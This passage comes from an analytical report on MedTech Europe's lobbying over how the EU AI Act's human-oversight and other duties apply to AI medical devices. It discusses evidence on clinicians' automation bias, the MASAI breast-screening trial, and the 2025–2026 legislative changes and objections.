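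The legislators adopted JURI's "safe state" wording but left out its exception. For insulin delivery, this is better than what MedTech Europe asked for. With the exception, a manufacturer could have argued that it need not provide a way to stop the device because stopping was dangerous. Under the adopted text, that danger is a reason to design a safer way to stop. The words "appropriate and proportionate" still leave some room for a device that has no safe way to stop.

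The refusal on timing probably matters less than it seems. Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system while it is in use, not that someone watch it all the time. Since the oversight measures must also suit the context, a laboratory that checks its results each morning has a good argument that it complies. It can't be certain, though, because the Act still contains the phrase that MedTech Europe called ambiguous.

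The adopted AI Act does not define a safe state, so an insulin pump's manufacturer and its notified body would have to agree on one. Technical standards could settle such questions, but in April 2025 *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* described the standards for testing compliance with Article 14 as still under development.

MedTech Europe was not solely responsible for the changes. Negotiators in the Council had been revising paragraph 4 since at least January 2022, partly to keep the requirements from being excessive. The association was satisfied with the result, and in a March 2024 paper it welcomed oversight requirements based on "contextual realities rather than a one-size-fits-all requirement". Its remaining complaints in that paper were about overlapping rules, standards and assessments.

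### How well clinicians catch the machine's mistakes

MedTech Europe had argued that AI that only gives advice is reassuring because the clinician has the final say. The adopted article's provision on automation bias is in tension with that argument, since legislators singled out advice as the case where people particularly need to be aware of the bias.

Experiments support the legislators. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

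The radiologists all had the final say. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

The experiment exaggerates the danger in some respects. A good program would be wrong much less often, and a wrong rating on the scale does not always mean a missed cancer. But rarer errors may be harder to catch, since a radiologist who has seen the program succeed many times has less reason to check it.

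An explanation from the system may not help clinicians much. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the 73% baseline, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

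Training does not remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a small randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half then received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors given unaltered advice. This is a problem for Article 14 as well as for MedTech Europe, because paragraph 4(b) requires only awareness of automation bias.

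These tests used prepared cases, and none measured harm to patients. A study of real colonoscopies raises the possibility that doctors gradually lose skill after they start using AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. They compared 795 examinations done without AI before its introduction with 648 done without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

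The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, that would seriously weaken oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer polyps alone is less able to notice what the AI has missed or to take over when someone switches it off.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on the other side comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, two read those with the highest scores, and the radiologists could see the AI's marks.

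Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was nearly the same. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that screening missed.

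Gommers and colleagues published that result in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI arrangement was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is much stronger evidence than the experiments on automation bias, because it comes from a large randomised trial in real screening. It supports MedTech Europe's broader claim that AI and clinicians can work well together. It does not show how often the radiologists corrected the AI, since every woman in the AI group had her images read by both. The AI might have produced most of the benefit, and the radiologists might have contributed little or a great deal. The trial also tested a particular way of dividing the work, with a second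 reader for the riskiest images. A hospital that buys the same program and only tells its radiologists to make the final decision is not using the arrangement that was tested.

Giving the radiologist the final say benefits the patient because it lets her compare the image with earlier ones, consider symptoms the program has no data on, and refuse to act on an obvious mistake. The patient can also identify who made the decision. But a final say does not ensure that the radiologist formed her own opinion, or had time to. This safeguard is weakest when the program leaves a tumour unmarked, because there is then nothing on the screen for her to reject.

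### Whether use-error rules cover automation bias

MedTech Europe might still reply that device law deals with this under another name. Point 5 of the MDR's Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error by reducing risks from the device's ergonomic features and environment of use as far as possible, and by considering the knowledge, experience and training of the intended users. Point 3 also requires them to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

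A notified body could interpret these rules as covering automation bias. Overreliance on a diagnostic program is foreseeable, and the screen's design can reduce or increase it. For example, the program could withhold its score until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. A manufacturer that took point 5 seriously would consider such a design, though it might slow the radiologist down.

The MDR does not mention automation bias, which does not fit well with the usual idea of a use error, such as misreading a score or pressing the wrong button. A radiologist who correctly reads a wrong score and trusts it is using the program much as its maker intended. If the radiologist misses a cancer as a result, the manufacturer may treat this as a failure of the program's accuracy, which it already considers acceptable, and never ask why the radiologist did not catch the mistake.

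An ordinary usability test could easily miss the problem too. If all the program's scores are correct, a radiologist who agrees with every one will appear to be using it well. To find out whether she is checking the scores, the manufacturer has to include some wrong ones, as Dratsch and colleagues did. Point 5 permits such a test but does not clearly require it.

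## From shared paperwork to a single route through device law, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 MedTech Europe accepted that clinical AI would have to comply with both the AI Act and device law. It asked for guidance on how the two fit together, technical standards that would serve both, and a single assessment. By 2026 it was backing a plan to stop applying most of the AI Act directly to medical devices and to write AI requirements into device law. This was close to its position of September 2020, before the AI Act existed.

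### Requests for more time in 2025

The AI Act's duties for devices were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. In August 2025, MedTech Europe's *The medical technology industry’s views on simplification of EU digital legislation* argued for a two-year postponement, to 2 August 2029.

The association argued that nobody was ready for the Act. It expected the harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general duties into technical detail, only in 2026, too late for manufacturers to apply them by 2027. Few notified bodies reportedly planned to seek designation under the Act. The association pointed out that the EU had already extended the deadlines in the device regulations four times, largely because authorities had designated notified bodies slowly or not at all. This was a good argument for some delay, since a manufacturer can't sell a new diagnostic program if no one can certify it, but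 the association did not explain why the delay had to last two years.

MedTech Europe also wanted the Commission to confirm that manufacturers could meet the AI Act's risk management duty by following the risk standards they already use for devices. The main one, ISO 14971, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. That definition would cover a mammogram program that misses more cancers in some women than in others, provided the manufacturer looks for the difference. Article 9 of the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination that damages nobody's health, and these fall outside the standard's definition. The request was therefore reasonable for most, but not all, of the work under Article 9.

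Another request concerned updates. The AI Act may require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", while device law and its guidance use the terms "substantial change" and "significant change". MedTech Europe feared that notified bodies would interpret these terms differently and that routine software updates would need repeated assessments.

In an August 2025 paper, the association still wanted AI rules to complement device law. That November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, with 2 August 2028 as the latest starting date for devices. MedTech Europe responded in *Europe’s health innovation needs true digital simplification* (2025), where it again asked for August 2029 and for a better definition of "substantial modification". It did not ask the legislators to move devices to Section B in either paper.

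### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

The Commission proposed that move itself on 16 December 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023), which would reform the two device regulations. Most of the reform is meant to make device certification cheaper and faster, but Article 4 would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B.

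The German Medical Association reproduced the clauses meant to fill the resulting gap. A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let the Commission amend the general safety and performance requirements through delegated acts, for instance to add requirements on emerging risks or technologies. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under a power granted in a law, and either Parliament or the Council can block it. A new Article 5(8) would require the Commission to "take into account" Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) when it used the Article 5(7) power for high-risk AI devices.

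Article 5(8) also mentions implementing acts and common specifications. These can settle how manufacturers should apply or meet the existing requirements, but a new requirement, such as event logging, would require a delegated act.

The proposed wording gives patients little assurance, because the Commission would have no duty to use its power and no deadline for doing so. It could also take Article 14 into account and then decide that devices needed only part of it.

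### Would devices remain "fully subject" to the AI Act?

In March 2026, the idea of moving devices to Section B also came up in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus. In the *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* (2026), dated 13 March, MedTech Europe, Digital Europe and 44 other associations objected to overlapping rules for products that safety laws already cover. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on 26 March. According to the trade publication Medical Device Network, a large majority supported moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B.

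Two weeks later, Alexander Olbrechts, MedTech Europe's director of digital health, defended the vote in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026). He wrote that AI devices "would remain fully subject to the relevant requirements in the AI Act", including those on transparency and human oversight. He said the only difference would be that notified bodies would assess them under device law.

Article 2(2) of the AI Act contradicts this. For high-risk products under Section B laws, it limits the applicable provisions to:

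- Article 6(1), which classifies the products as high-risk;
- Article 60a, which lets member states allow testing in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review;
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, but only to the extent that the sector's own law has integrated the high-risk requirements.

The July 2026 version of the list does not include Articles 12 to 15 or 26, and the version in force when Olbrechts wrote was no broader on the duties at issue. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* gives the same interpretation, that the move would exempt devices from most of the Act's requirements.

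If the move took effect before the Commission had written any AI requirements into device law, the maker of the mammogram program would no longer have the duties that Articles 12 and 13 add to device law, such as those on event logs and information about training data.

Article 14 would disappear completely, so no rule would expressly require a way to override the program or stop it safely. Losing Article 15 would leave the smallest gap, mainly the duty to control feedback loops.

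The Commission could restore all of these by amending Annex I of the MDR, but Article 26 is much harder to replace. Annex I lists requirements for devices, so it can require the program to let a radiologist reject a score, but it is not a suitable place to require the hospital to appoint a radiologist with enough training, authority and support to do so. Some national laws would help. Germany's ordinance on the operation of medical devices, for example, includes rules on users' qualifications. Patients elsewhere would depend on their own country's rules.

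Olbrechts's article also called for AI requirements in Annex I that explicitly reflected Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Section 3 includes the hospital's duties. If the Commission did all this, patients might lose little. But these requirements depended on later legislation, and the move to Section B would not create them by itself.

### Pathology software and glucose monitors

Olbrechts gave two examples of unnecessary duplication. The first was a company whose AI helps pathologists find cancer in tissue samples. The company already has to show clinical validity, manage safety throughout the product's life and monitor the product after sale. Olbrechts wrote that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check".

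The AI Act does not create such a pathway, because Article 43(3) makes its requirements part of the device assessment. Some of the extra requirements would also be useful. If a laboratory replaced its slide scanner and the program began to miss tumours, event logs could show when its scores changed and which patients' samples needed another look.

The second example was a continuous glucose monitor with AI. Olbrechts argued that the risk to the patient was inseparable from the device, so assessors should deal with both together. That is right, because the effect of a prediction error depends on what the sensor, the alarm and the wearer do next, which an assessor who looked only at the algorithm could miss. But this is an argument for a single assessment, which Section A already allows. The wearer has no duties under Article 26, so for a monitor used at home the move would mainly put at risk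 the duties on design and instructions.

Critics had warned of a period when neither set of rules clearly applied, because the AI safeguards would depend on future delegated acts and standards. Olbrechts called this concern legitimate and said MedTech Europe shared it. A commentator quoted by Medical Device Network, who otherwise welcomed the change, also expected a "disorderly transition".

The other concession was that not all notified bodies had the skills to assess AI. Olbrechts wanted investment and AI-specific criteria for designating them. The AI Act has its own designation procedure, but it would no longer cover device assessments after a move to Section B, so device law would need a replacement.

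### MedTech Europe's amendments of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 MedTech Europe published its proposed changes to the Commission's text in *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026). They would require the Commission, within 12 months of the reform's entry into force, to adopt a delegated act adding AI requirements to Annex I. The act would have to "reflect" the relevant requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act in a way consistent with the rest of Annex I.

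This improved on the Commission's proposal by replacing an optional power with a duty and a deadline. But it was narrower than what Olbrechts had called for a month earlier. Section 2 ends at Article 15, so the amendment did not cover the hospital's duties in Article 26 or the rules in Article 19 on how long manufacturers must keep logs. A manufacturer might therefore have had to build a program that could log its own activity, but not to keep the logs. The word "relevant" also left the Commission some choice.

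MedTech Europe argued that aviation showed the approach worked, since the EU's aviation safety agency integrates AI requirements into its existing rules. This was premature, because the AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone. The comparison is also imperfect, because a central EU agency certifies aircraft designs, whereas dozens of notified bodies assess medical devices, and by Olbrechts's own account their knowledge of AI varies.

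### What the legislators adopted in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved only machinery to Section B. Contrary to Parliament's earlier position, the MDR and IVDR stayed in Section A. The AI Act's duties for devices will start on 2 August 2028.

| MedTech Europe's request | Result in the regulation |
|---|---|
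| Start the duties on 2 August 2029 | They start on 2 August 2028 |
| Let notified bodies use their existing device codes for AI designation | A new list of AI codes |
| Exempt devices in clinical studies from the Act | Testing in real-world conditions allowed, under a testing plan |
| Align "substantial modification" with device law | Definition unchanged |
| Accept device risk standards as proof of compliance | The Commission must request standards that help manufacturers comply with both laws |
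| Apply AI requirements only through device law | Refused, but the Commission can limit duplicate duties |

The last concession, in the new Article 2(13), allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products under Section A laws. It can do so only where the sector's law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well on the point concerned, and the limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying the systems, duties and conditions. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

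This is close to MedTech Europe's December 2022 proposal that the Act treat a requirement as fulfilled to the extent that device law addresses it. The power does not cover Article 26, so the hospital's duties under that article would not change.

Products already on the market get further relief. If a manufacturer starts selling a program before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. It is not obvious whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, and the answer may matter a lot for screening programs.

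The regulation's treatment of machinery shows how legislators can move a sector to Section B with stronger safeguards than the Commission proposed for devices. The Commission must adopt delegated acts for machinery that ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant requirements in Section 2 and those on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Even these acts do not have to reflect Article 26.

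### Doctors, consumer groups and testing companies object

The July regulation did not end the dispute, because the December 2025 proposal was a separate bill. The day after the regulation's adoption, the German Medical Association published a response that supported the general aims of the device reform but objected to the AI provisions as drafted. It argued that doctors must be able to oversee any AI recommendations in diagnosis and treatment because they are responsible for the whole process, and that such important rules belong in the regulation itself.

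That argument is strongest for the hospital's duties, which hardly fit into an annex about devices. It is weaker for Article 14, because a delegated act could well require a manufacturer to provide an override function. In practice, however, the Commission might never adopt such an act.

The association's first choice was to drop the move. Otherwise, it wanted the MDR to incorporate both Section 2 and Article 26, or at least to require the Commission to "include" them in its delegated acts. It also asked that the move not take effect until the new rules did. The postponement to August 2028 makes this easier. If the reform entered into force by mid-2027 and the Commission met MedTech Europe's 12-month deadline, the new requirements could be ready about when the AI Act's duties would have started anyway. A later agreement would probably leave a gap.

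The German Medical Association had a related worry about compensation. The same bill would delete the MDR's requirement that manufacturers have enough financial cover for claims over defective devices, and would end the EU representative's joint liability when a manufacturer is based outside the EU. The association argued that patients need stronger claims if the checks before sale become lighter. Without them, a woman whose cancer was missed by a foreign company's program might win her case and still not be paid.

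On 15 July six organisations published a letter to the legislators, available as CPME's *Open Joint Letter* (2026). CPME represents European doctors. The other signatories were the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC, the digital rights group CDT Europe, the hospital pharmacists' association EAHP and the hospital federation HOPE. HOPE was asking to keep the duties in Article 26 even though they would fall on hospitals.

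The signatories called the proposal an "unacceptable rollback". They argued that the two laws already share technical documentation, quality management and a declaration of conformity, and that health-related incidents go through the existing reporting system for devices. They also objected to reopening a question that Parliament and the Council had just settled.

The signatories were right that the Act already avoids most of the double paperwork, but they went too far in writing that the problem "has already been solved". The Act and device law still use different tests for software changes, because the legislators did not change the definition of "substantial modification". Notified bodies can make a single application for both designations only where the sector's own law provides for it. The signatories also listed accuracy and cybersecurity among the safeguards that would become inapplicable,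 although device law has its own requirements on both.

The table compares the main versions.

| Version | Requirements in Articles 12 to 15 | Hospital's duties in Article 26 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law, which the six organisations want to keep | Apply directly | Apply directly | From 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's proposal for devices | Commission must take them into account if it adopts AI requirements | Not included | No deadline |
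| MedTech Europe's amendment | Commission must reflect the relevant ones | Not included | Within 12 months of entry into force |
| German Medical Association's alternative | Included | Included | Before the move takes effect |
| Adopted rules for machinery | Commission must reflect the relevant ones | Not included | By 2 August 2028 |

Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which own notified bodies, also opposed the move. In September, as EU health ministers met, TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against a "Sektor-Exit", meaning a whole sector leaving the AI Act under cover of the device reform. These companies earn money from testing and MedTech Europe's members earn it from selling devices, so both sides have a financial interest.

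### The position in December 2026

In March a large majority in Parliament supported the move, but by July, according to CPME and its co-signatories, a draft opinion from the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection had rejected it.

On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on the device reform in December. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, TÜV-Verband said the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety and warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks. Its reaction suggests that the committee had not ruled out such exemptions.

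The reform can become law only if Parliament and the Council agree on a text. Meanwhile the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the AI Act's duties it will limit under Article 2(13). That power covers only products under Section A laws, so the Commission may have to specify the limits for medical devices without knowing whether they will stay in Section A.
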